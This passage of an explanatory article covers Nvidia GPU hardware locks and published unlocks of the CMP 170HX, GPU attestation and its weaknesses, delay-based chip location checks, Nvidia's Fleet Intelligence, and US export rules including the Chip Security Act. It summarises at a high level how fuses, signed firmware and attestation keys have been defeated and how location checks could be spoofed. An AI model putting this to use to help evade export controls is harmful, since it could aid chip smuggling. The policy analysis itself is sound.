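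The unlocks probably caused most of this, but memory was also in short supply. The A100 became more expensive too, and nobody needed to unlock it. Tom's Hardware gave a starting price of around $11,500 for the 80 GB version when it covered the software, and by November Tom's Hardware was reporting that one could cost $20,000 or more. (The first figure is from the bottom of the range and the second is nearer the top, so the real increase is smaller than it looks.)

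Much of the gain from the unlocks went to people who already owned the cards. A buyer who paid $250 and unlocked 64 GB got memory for about $4 per gigabyte. A $3,000 card that reaches 80 GB works out to about $38 per gigabyte, before counting labour and the risk of a bad card. That is still far below the $250 per gigabyte for a $20,000 A100. Buyers also risk fraud, because some sellers reportedly use the news to charge more for cards that may not unlock at all.

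### What Nvidia can repair

Kate first told Nvidia's product security team about the fuse flaw, and went public only after another researcher had also found it. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has not commented publicly.

Nvidia can fix Booter and sign the new version, which would help owners keep intruders out of their GPUs but would do little to stop an owner from unlocking a CMP 170HX. The host computer supplies Booter when the driver starts, so the owner can keep using the flawed version and decline any update that would raise the minimum version set in the card's fuses.

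Firmware can't repair the fuse flaw, because the circuit that fails to protect the fuses and the meaning of each fuse are both part of the silicon. Nvidia can change them only in future dies. It could release a driver that doesn't work with an 80 GB CMP 170HX, but the owner of such a card already runs a modified driver. Blown fuses are also permanent, so once Kate has blown the extra fuses, nobody, not even Nvidia, can return the card to its original state.

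### How far the results carry

The flaw Pry found on a CMP 170HX also exists in other Nvidia products. Hobbyists later used it on GeForce cards from the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, launched between 2018 and 2022. Nvidia limits these cards to half speed in a kind of matrix multiplication that AI programs often use, which multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits. Removing the limit raised the RTX 4090's peak rate from 165.6 to 331.6 trillion operations per second.

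The practical gains were smaller. Tom's Hardware reports that one owner's RTX 4090 ran 16-bit matrix multiplications 12% to 34% faster. An RTX 3090 Ti gained 35% to 94%, depending on the number format. Chatbots produced text at about the same speed as before, because memory bandwidth limits that speed. Tests cover only some card models, and one RTX 3080 Ti with 20 GB stayed at half speed, so owners can't tell from a card's generation alone whether the unlock will work.

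This means owners of RTX 30 and 40 series cards can now change some of the settings protected by the signature check that hobbyists couldn't defeat in 2023. The check still works, but owners can bypass it for those settings. Nvidia probably shares much of Booter's code between generations, which saves effort and helps it fix a bug everywhere at once, but also means that a flaw found on an obscure mining card can affect millions of gaming cards.

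The evidence doesn't cover Hopper and Blackwell, the newer data-centre generations. The developer of one of the GeForce unlocks calls them "out of scope for this approach". They start up through a dedicated security processor, so the route through Booter may not exist there. That is a reason to doubt that Pry's exact method would work on them, but their firmware could still contain similar mistakes. Those chips cost far more than a second-hand mining card, so fewer hobbyists can afford to experiment on them.

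Kate's result is narrower still because it concerns one die design from 2020 and depended on two weaknesses together. A disturbance in the power supply could defeat the write protection, and blown fuses could relax restrictions. A later chip that corrected either weakness would resist the same attack. Nvidia promised protection against fault injection after the 2021 attack on the Tegra X2, too late for GA100. It is still unknown whether Hopper and Blackwell have adequate protection, or fuses that can only restrict.

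Pry's flaw also matters to people who rent GPUs and don't want to unlock them. King of Computer Media warns that confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell relies heavily on privileged firmware, and that a flaw like Booter's could let a compromised host or a malicious customer break that protection. Pry's paper recommends requiring GPU makers to provide security analyses that cover hardware-driven memory copies, which ordinary tools overlook.

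## Can a distant party tell that a chip has been altered?

A regulator in another country can't inspect a CMP 170HX to see whether its owner has unlocked extra memory, and has to rely on what the owner's computer sends. That is weak evidence, because the owner can install a driver that reports any amount of memory. With attestation, the regulator doesn't have to trust the driver, because the chip itself signs a statement about its identity and firmware. The owner's computer passes the statement on but can't change it without invalidating the signature.

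### How attestation works

The party that asks for the statement is called the verifier. The exchange has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the chip a large random number, called a nonce.
2. The chip collects measurements, which are hashes of its firmware.
3. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements together, using a secret key that no other chip has.
4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the measurements with the maker's published values for approved firmware.

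The nonce prevents an owner from recording a good report, altering the chip, and sending the old report whenever anyone asks. It has to be long, because a 16-bit nonce has only 65,536 possible values, and an owner could record a report for each of them before altering the chip. With 256 bits, the verifier will practically never send the same nonce twice.

The verifier can't keep a list of every GPU's public key, so it uses certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The maker signs certificates for the keys of its factories or product lines, and those keys sign certificates for individual chips. The verifier needs only the maker's own key, called the root, to check the whole chain.

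Unlike the signature check at start-up, attestation doesn't stop firmware from running. A chip may still start an old release with a known flaw, but the verifier will see that release's hash in the report and can refuse to trust the chip.

### Attestation on Hopper and Blackwell

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation, and built in attestation to support it. Attestation is meant to show customers, before they send data or a model to a rented GPU, that the GPU is genuine and in a mode that stops the cloud provider from accessing them.

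The GPU can't provide all of this proof, because the customer's program also runs on an ordinary processor in the same server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the verifier checks a report from an Intel processor and another from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the checks succeed.

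Nvidia has published little about how its side works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) by intercepting messages between an H100 and its driver and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. Nvidia burns a secret key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture, and apparently only one of the GPU's security processors can read it. At start-up, the GPU derives a second key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The GPU signs the reports with this second key.

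The verifier on an H100 system is a program that runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. The last is Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier replaces this with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a complete false chain. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

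The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component, and lists the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions, checks Nvidia's signature on them, and compares them with the hashes in the report. If any hash doesn't match, the verifier treats the GPU as not being in the expected state. If they all match, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

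Nvidia supplies the root key, the reference values and the revocation service, so a verifier who uses this system has to trust Nvidia about which chips are genuine and which firmware is acceptable. That suits Nvidia's customers, and perhaps the US government, but a country that suspects Nvidia of cooperating with Washington would learn little from a valid report.

### What a valid report leaves open

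Jon Pry's unlock of the CMP 170HX would probably have got past attestation if the card had supported it. (It doesn't, because it predates Hopper.) Pry took control of Booter while it was running and didn't alter its file, so a hash computed when the GPU loaded it would have matched the value Nvidia expected.

Challenging the chip again later doesn't necessarily reveal tampering. If the chip measures its firmware only at start-up, the second challenge returns a new signature on the same stored hashes. The nonce guarantees that the signature is recent, but the measurement can be as old as the last reset.

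Kate's unlock poses a different problem because she changed fuses and left the firmware alone. An attestation report would reveal the change only if one of its measurements covered the fuse settings or something that depends on them. Gu and colleagues say the H100 measures its configuration as well as its firmware, but without a public specification an outsider can't tell whether those measurements include the amount of enabled memory. A regulator who wanted to use attestation to protect product specifications would need Nvidia to confirm that they do.

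A matching hash shows that the GPU loaded the release Nvidia approved, but that release may have flaws that nobody has yet found or fixed. Gu and colleagues examined what a hostile host could still see after an H100 entered confidential mode. They tried to read about 4.2 million locations through which the host normally controls the GPU. Nearly all returned zero, as they should if Nvidia is hiding them, but 1,042 returned other values, and the researchers couldn't determine what most of these locations were for. They also found that the GPU and driver encrypted the contents of their messages but left much of the surrounding information readable, and that a host could alter some of it to repeat, reorder or drop commands. They reported the problems to Nvidia. These weaknesses threaten a customer's privacy more than they threaten a product lock, but a GPU with them would have passed attestation.

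Extracting a chip's key is worse, because whoever has it can sign any report, including one that lists the hashes of approved firmware while the chip runs something else. Nvidia can revoke the chip's certificate, but only after it learns that the key has leaked, and a careful attacker's reports look the same as the chip's own. Each GPU has its own key, so one extraction compromises one GPU, but the danger is much greater if the method is cheap enough to repeat on thousands.

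A chip may also never answer a request for a report, and Nvidia's design doesn't try to prevent this. Gu and colleagues describe the system's threat model, which is the list of attacks it is meant to withstand. The model assumes that whoever controls the host can cut off service at any time. This is a small problem for a cloud customer, who can withhold the data and go to another provider if no valid report arrives.

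A regulator is in a weaker position because it has nothing to withhold from a chip that stops reporting, and the chip may have stopped for an ordinary reason. Suppose 100,000 GPUs should report every week, and 2% miss a given week because of repairs, network faults or idle servers. The regulator then has 2,000 GPUs to investigate, and 50 smuggled ones would be hard to spot among them. Tracking the same chips for several months would help, because most faults get repaired and a smuggled chip keeps missing reports.

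The threat model also leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues consider these technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Leaving them out is reasonable when the adversary is a dishonest employee of a cloud provider, but less so when it is a state with enough chips to risk destroying some.

### Forged reports from server processors

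TEE.fail, an attack published by academics in 2025, extracted attestation keys from recent Intel server processors, which work alongside GPUs in servers. On AMD's processors, it recovered only signing keys that software was using inside a protected virtual machine, not AMD's attestation key. The attack required physical access to the server, and both companies replied that their protections are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

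A second result, from 2026, needed no physical access. It concerns AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, which have an elegant method for dealing with old firmware. Each processor has a secret root seed and derives a different signing key for each firmware version by hashing the seed repeatedly. Versions run from 0 to 255, and older versions get more rounds of hashing. In simplified form, for version v,

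key seed for version v = the root seed hashed 255 − v times

So version 7 gets the seed after 248 rounds of hashing, and version 10 gets it after 245. An attacker who takes over version 7 would have to undo three rounds to sign as version 10, and nobody knows how to reverse a good hash. Milan lets an owner go back to an old, flawed version of one part of its start-up firmware, but this method lets a verifier detect it.

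The method depends on keeping the root seed secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the seed and could then forge valid reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released. They needed administrator control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware memory, both of which an owner has. The underlying flaw is that AMD protected the secret fuses from being read after start-up but not from being written, which is similar to the flaw Kate reported on GA100. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with this kind of attestation. AMD acknowledged the firmware flaw that the attack begins with and issued a security notice.

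Neither result involved extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. They matter for Nvidia's confidential computing because it relies on the processor's protection, and Gu and colleagues note that anyone who breaks into the protected virtual machine also undermines the GPU's security. A regulator who only wanted to identify GPUs could rely on the GPU's signature alone, which a forged processor report wouldn't affect. But the processor results show that a mistake in the silicon can expose the key even when the attestation is well designed.

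### Why Rowhammer is a separate problem

Some widely reported attacks on Nvidia GPUs have little to do with locks or attestation. Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in which reading one row of cells very often flips some of the bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used it on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, to let an ordinary program read and change other programs' data on the GPU. The program could then take control of the host computer.

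Nvidia's standard advice was to switch on error correction, which defeated the attacks known at the time. In August 2026 another University of Toronto group, with several of the same members as the first, published GPUThor, an attack that works with error correction on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that it succeeded on four Ampere workstation cards. Nvidia's security notice recommends combining error correction with stricter isolation of the host's memory. The researchers say a complete fix requires new hardware. Nobody has observed these attack patterns flipping bits on cards with HBM, although the researchers reportedly believe that part of the attack could still work on an A100.

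These attacks threaten people who share a GPU or run programs they don't trust. An attacker with an ordinary program's limited access gains the same powers as the driver, or full control of the host. The machine's owner already has this access, and it isn't enough to unlock a CMP 170HX. A Rowhammer attack doesn't help an owner forge a signature or change a fuse.

### Locating a chip by delay

A chip that can prove its identity can also give some evidence of where it is. Smugglers often import GPUs legally into a third country and then send them on, so several US proposals would have chipmakers check that exported chips stay where they should be. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do this because its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

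The method that Transformer describes measures how long the chip takes to answer. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to make the journey twice, so a reply after t milliseconds means that

distance ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

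A reply within 10 ms means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables take indirect routes, network equipment adds delay, and signing the reply takes time.

An owner can delay the reply, but that only enlarges the circle in which the chip might be, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. The owner can't make the reply arrive earlier without moving the chip or its key closer, because the chip can't sign a random challenge before receiving it and the signal can't travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the key is nearby.

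Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur accepts replies within 10 ms. A data centre on Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 1,900 km away.

| Where the chip is | Where its key is | Earliest reply | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km from the landmark | In the chip | 0.2 ms | Yes |
| 20 km from the landmark, with replies held back 15 ms | In the chip | 15.2 ms | No |
| Hainan | In the chip | 19 ms | No |
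| Hainan | Also in a device 20 km from the landmark | 0.2 ms | Yes |

As the last row shows, the method depends heavily on the key, because the landmark measures the distance to whatever signs the reply. If someone copies the key out of the GPU, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer for it while the GPU works in China. The landmark could detect this only if the GPU in China also answered challenges, which its owner would prevent.

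Signals can also travel faster than 200 km per millisecond. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a private radio link could answer within 10 ms from up to 1,500 km away. That limit would still exclude Hainan. Building such a link across a sea or a border would be expensive and conspicuous, but a cautious verifier can assume the higher speed and accept a wider circle.

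Location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a chip would have to sign and return its answer to a landmark there within roughly 1.3 ms for the verifier to be sure it was still in Vietnam. The verifier could subtract a typical signing time from the measurement, but each millisecond subtracted shifts the result by 100 km, so overestimating the signing time could make a chip in China seem to be in Vietnam. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to timing the round trip to within about a third of a millisecond.

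Several landmark servers can locate a chip more precisely than one, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is tiny compared with the value of the chips. The firmware update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million. A demonstration with H100s used servers rented from Google, so a verifier may not need to install its own.

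A location check can also reveal very little about the owner's work. It establishes a chip's identity and approximate distance from the landmark without needing access to the data the chip is processing.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, generally available since May 2026, combines monitoring, attestation and location. TRT World reported on an early version that Nvidia was showing privately before the release. An Nvidia official said the service would rely on the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia-run servers, according to that report.

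It mostly does ordinary maintenance. According to NVIDIA (2026), it monitors power use, temperature, how busy each GPU is, memory bandwidth, the condition of the links between GPUs, and memory errors. It also checks that drivers, firmware and BIOS settings are consistent across a data centre. An operator with thousands of GPUs can use it to find an overheating server or a failing card before the fault ruins a long computation.

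The data-centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent collects the data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, where the operator can view all its GPUs together. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so customers can see what the agent sends. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the service can't switch a GPU off or change how it works.

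ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service can confirm that a GPU runs approved firmware, using the same remote attestation and reference values as confidential computing. The service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists attestation only for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. A Hopper GPU may therefore appear in the inventory without this proof of its identity.

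A dishonest operator could modify the agent, which runs on a computer the operator controls, to report false temperatures, a false list of GPUs or a false location. Keeping the agent's code secret wouldn't prevent this for long. Only data that the GPU signs is protected, and that protection depends on how secure the GPU's signing key is.

Nvidia hasn't said publicly whether the location check meets this standard. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also says the service estimates location from server data and communication delays. If the GPU signs each timed challenge, the operator would have to extract its key to fake a nearby location. If the agent only measures how long the server takes to reach Nvidia over the network, it locates the server, and the operator could run the agent on a server with no GPUs.

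Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, when it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the service. Epoch AI estimates that total AI chip sales by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. That estimate includes other companies' chips and counts a newer GPU as more than one H100, but even so, the service probably covers no more than a few percent of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

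Those GPUs are also unlikely to be the ones a smuggling investigator is looking for. The service was optional until the announcement, and Jacobs pointed out that an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, which wanted the monitoring. TecnoAndroid notes that the number of GPUs covered doesn't measure how well the service prevents diversion.

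Compulsory reporting helps only if somebody compares the GPUs that report with a list of the GPUs that should. Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, so it could make such a list for direct customers, but GPUs sold through distributors are harder to track. It hasn't announced a penalty for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia plans to keep sending inspectors to customers' sites, where they can find out whether a GPU that has stopped reporting is broken, in storage or gone.

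## Which export rules depend on these locks?

Location checks help a government find out whether an exported chip is still where its buyer promised to keep it. US export rules also depend on how powerful the chip is. Since 2022 Nvidia has sold Chinese customers several versions of its data-centre GPUs with part of their performance disabled. A rule that allows the export of such chips works only as long as that performance stays disabled.

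### The A800 and the limit it had to miss

In late August 2022, Nvidia and AMD said the US Commerce Department had placed export controls on some of their advanced chips, including the A100 (Euronews, 2022). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed with a general rule in October, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave China's military modernisation as the reason. According to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, a chip needed a licence if it reached both 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 600 GB/s of data transfer. The A100 met both limits, since it does 624 trillion such operations per second, 4% over the first, and its NVLink connections to other GPUs alone carry 600 GB/s.

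Nvidia only had to stay below one of the two thresholds. It kept the A100's arithmetic speed, slowed its connections to other GPUs to 400 GB/s, and sold the result in China as the A800. The A100 has twelve NVLink connections of 50 GB/s each, so Nvidia may have switched off four of them. The slower connections make little difference to an A800 working alone, but they matter more when many GPUs train one model together, because the GPUs constantly exchange results.

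The A800's successor, the H800, was a version of the H100 with the same kind of cut in data transfer speed. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia kept both the A800 and H800 below 600 GB/s. The H800's NVLink connections run at 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s on the H100.

Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022, in a statement carried by Euronews, that the A800 met the US government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The wording closely follows the rule, which covered any chip "having or being programmable to have" the higher transfer rate. If owners could have reached that rate by changing a setting, the A800 would still have been subject to export controls, so Nvidia needed a lock and had to be able to say that owners could not defeat it.

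The kind of lock Nvidia used on the A800 is less clear. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the chip's hardware ensures the limit, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, which suggests fuses or missing components rather than the driver. HotHardware guessed in *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* that Nvidia had used something like its limiter for gaming cards, which miners had largely defeated by then, but Nvidia's own statement is better evidence.

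The A800 uses the same GA100 die as the CMP 170HX. Pry's and Kate's published results are for the mining card, and neither restored an NVLink connection. But if Nvidia set the A800's limit in GA100's fuses, the limit depends on the same write protection that Kate says she got past. Nvidia's statement may therefore be false now, even if it was true of every method known in 2022.

### A score for arithmetic

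The A800's exemption lasted about a year. In October 2023, Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with simpler ones, and transfer speed was no longer among them. The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP), which a company calculates as

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A GPU that works with shorter numbers can usually do more operations per second, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out that advantage. For the A100 in 16-bit precision, the score is

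312 × 16 = 4,992

and the 8-bit figure, 624 × 8, gives the same result. The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. For the A100 that is

4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

A data-centre chip falls into the stricter of two categories if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The A100 meets both tests, and so does the A800, which has the same arithmetic performance and the same die. The density test prevents a maker from avoiding the stricter category by dividing a powerful design into several small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800.

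A second category covers less powerful chips. It begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed its next product for China, the H20, around these thresholds. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. The TPP is just below 2,400, and the density is too low to trigger the other test. The disabled parts of the die still count towards its area, which lowers the density.

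According to its specifications, the H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, but about two-thirds of its speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (44 trillion operations per second compared with 67 trillion). Switching off SMs would slow both by the same proportion, so Nvidia must also have slowed the tensor cores in the SMs that still work, much as it slowed fused multiply-adds on the CMP 170HX. The specifications don't show whether fuses or firmware slow the tensor cores.

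The score doesn't include memory. The H20 has 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100. Memory bandwidth limits how quickly a chatbot produces text, so the H20 was much better at that job than you would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed.

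### Does a disabled circuit count?

A lock on SMs matters legally only if the export rule measures a chip as its maker configured it. If the rule measured what the whole die could do, a chip with some SMs locked would need the same licence as the full version.

The 2022 rule was between these two readings. It didn't count everything on the die, but it did count any transfer speed that someone could program the chip to reach. The technical notes to the current rule define the arithmetic rate as the highest theoretically possible, which they take to be the highest rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. This leaves out disabled SMs, because manufacturers don't advertise them.

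In practice, the rule measures the chip as the maker sells it, and the H20 is stronger evidence of this than the rule's wording. The H20 uses the same die as the H100, which scores 15,832, yet Nvidia exported it without a licence until April 2025. US officials knew this, so they can't have been counting the H20's disabled and slowed circuits.

The table applies the rule to the chips discussed so far. The figures for the CMP 170HX are the A100's rating scaled by the number of SMs, since both cards run at up to 1,410 MHz.

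| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | TPP per mm² | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Stricter |
| H100 and H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Stricter |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither |
| CMP 170HX, 70 SMs at full speed | 202 | 3,236 | 3.9 | Second |
| CMP 170HX, 120 SMs | 347 | 5,547 | 6.7 | Stricter |
| CMP 170HX, 126 SMs | 364 | 5,824 | 7.1 | Stricter |

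These are peak rates, and the software-unlocked cards reached only about 163 trillion in practice. The rule also largely exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers don't design or market them for data centres. A mining card with 70 SMs could probably use that exemption, but not after Kate's unlock.

The hidden memory does not affect any of these scores. A CMP 170HX with 80 GB has the same TPP as one with 8 GB, although it can run far larger AI models. The legally important locks are those on SMs and arithmetic speed. A lock on memory capacity matters more to a regulator who wants to know what a chip can be used for than to one applying these thresholds.

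The rule applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, which limits what it can do about an unlocked one. If a company lawfully exports a reduced chip and the buyer restores it a year later, the company's paperwork was still correct at the time of export. The buyer may be in a country where US officials can't inspect the chip or punish anyone for altering it.

### The H200 and testing before export

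The US government took a different approach in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for the H200, a chip whose performance Nvidia had not reduced. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended its presumption that it would refuse to license such chips for customers in China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The US government also takes a 25% fee on the sales, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings.

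BIS seems to have chosen the limits to fit two products. The H200 scores 15,832 with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and AMD's MI325X scores 20,800 with 6,000 GB/s, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Both qualify as they are, so neither needs a lock.

Other conditions make it pointless to create a reduced chip for this route. The chip must have been on sale in the US when BIS published the rule, and shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers. A version made only for China has no US customers, so its shipment limit would be zero.

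The rule adds a check that would have been useful for the A800. Before a shipment leaves the US, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from it and confirm the figures in the application, including TPP, memory bandwidth, the speed of connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in the package. The applicant must also explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch.

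A performance test measures only the memory that is enabled. If someone had sent a locked CMP 170HX to such a laboratory, the benchmarks would have confirmed the 8 GB that Nvidia advertised. To find the rest, the laboratory would have to identify the memory stacks in the package or get Nvidia's records of what it disabled. BIS asks for the "copackaged" memory capacity, and if BIS reads "copackaged" literally, an exporter would have to declare memory that is present but locked.

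The H200 route is currently little used. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Bloomberg, 4 December 2026). Congress is close to passing the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to keep newer Blackwell-class chips out of China for at least 18 months. If Nvidia then offered a reduced Blackwell, officials would have to decide again whether to judge the chip by its settings or its die.

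### The Chip Security Act

Performance limits don't help once someone smuggles a chip whose performance hasn't been reduced. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would address this by requiring a way to detect whether an exported chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and one of the Act's original sponsors, then proposed adding similar text to the annual defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

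His text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip a company exports. The mechanism can be outside the chip. The text allows several methods, and some depend much more than others on the chip's own security.

| Accepted method | Does it depend on the chip's security? |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site | Little, if inspectors can identify the chips themselves |
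| Periodic statements from a US company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips | No, but the company must keep secure control of them |
| Timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware | Yes, because someone who extracts the signing key can answer from elsewhere |
| Any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" | Depends on the method |

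The second method, which the bill calls an attestation, is a company's statement about its inventory. It is unrelated to the signed reports a GPU produces about its own firmware.

The Act covers chips that the existing export categories control, along with equivalent or very similar products. A lock that keeps a chip below the TPP thresholds could therefore also exempt it from tracking, unless Commerce decided that the chip was similar enough to include. The Act also excludes products that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, so an RTX 4090 that a workshop has converted to 48 GB would probably fall outside it, whatever its new owner used it for.

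Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (disabling a chip when it leaves an approved area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Not requiring hardware changes is realistic for chips built before such a law, because the maker can still change only their firmware. The first location checks would therefore have whatever protection Nvidia has already put into its GPUs.

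Commerce may require companies to report when a mechanism can't confirm a chip's location, including when there is evidence of tampering. Within two years, and annually for three years after that, the department must assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms. Each assessment must estimate the cost of defeating the methods "at-scale". This estimate is sensible because the threat depends mostly on how cheaply a smuggler can repeat an attack.

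The Chip Security Act's timetable has become slower and some of its duties weaker. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the committee's version doubled the original deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. Under the committee's version, Commerce had to include the reporting requirement in its final rule, but under Huizenga's June text it "may" do so. The June text also requires the first mechanisms only to the extent that they match recommendations Commerce itself will write.

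Rehman says she has no legal training, but one of her objections doesn't depend on legal expertise. The bill provides for periodic audits but doesn't require surprise ones. An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can bring chips back for the day or borrow some. She points out that nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. She would also require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which the bill only permits.

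The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need 10 more staff at an average of $240,000 a year each, or a total of $12 million up to 2031. That may be enough to write rules and process applications, but it wouldn't pay for many inspectors to visit data centres around the world.

### The argument over feasibility

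The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site relaying MIT Technology Review. Several trade associations also asked in a letter for the technology to be validated globally before it became compulsory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that this demand was circular, because nobody can validate tracking at that scale without deploying it. It added that prototypes already run on H100s, and that Nvidia has called software-based location checks technically feasible to develop.

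Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia was also more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical requirements with the company's representatives, they replied that of course they could do it. His account fits the evidence from the prototypes, but Foster concedes that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

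The two sides are partly answering different questions. A prototype shows that an honest operator's GPU can prove roughly where it is, but not how the system would cope with an operator who has physical access, a laboratory and a reason to cheat. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, acknowledges that location checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof ones built into the hardware. It argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable if each chip's location has to be faked separately, but it would fail if someone found a flaw that software could exploit on every chip of the same model, as Pry did with Booter.

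The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks would make the chips less secure. The risk is real because any new code in privileged firmware can contain mistakes, but its size depends on the design. A check that only signs a random number, using an attestation function the GPU already has, adds much less code than one that also accepts commands from outside.

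Cost is a weaker objection to timed replies than it was. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded in September 2026 that they were the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae's account of the MIT Technology Review article. The same article described them as the hardest to evade. However, a chip must be installed and running before it can reply, so the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes. The paper suggests using timed replies as a first check, and sending inspectors or asking for video when something looks wrong.

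By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. Eastland reports that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to include it in the final defence bill with few changes. Congress had not yet published the bill's final text or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances are good. If it becomes law in December, the one-year deadline for the first mechanisms would fall at the end of 2027.

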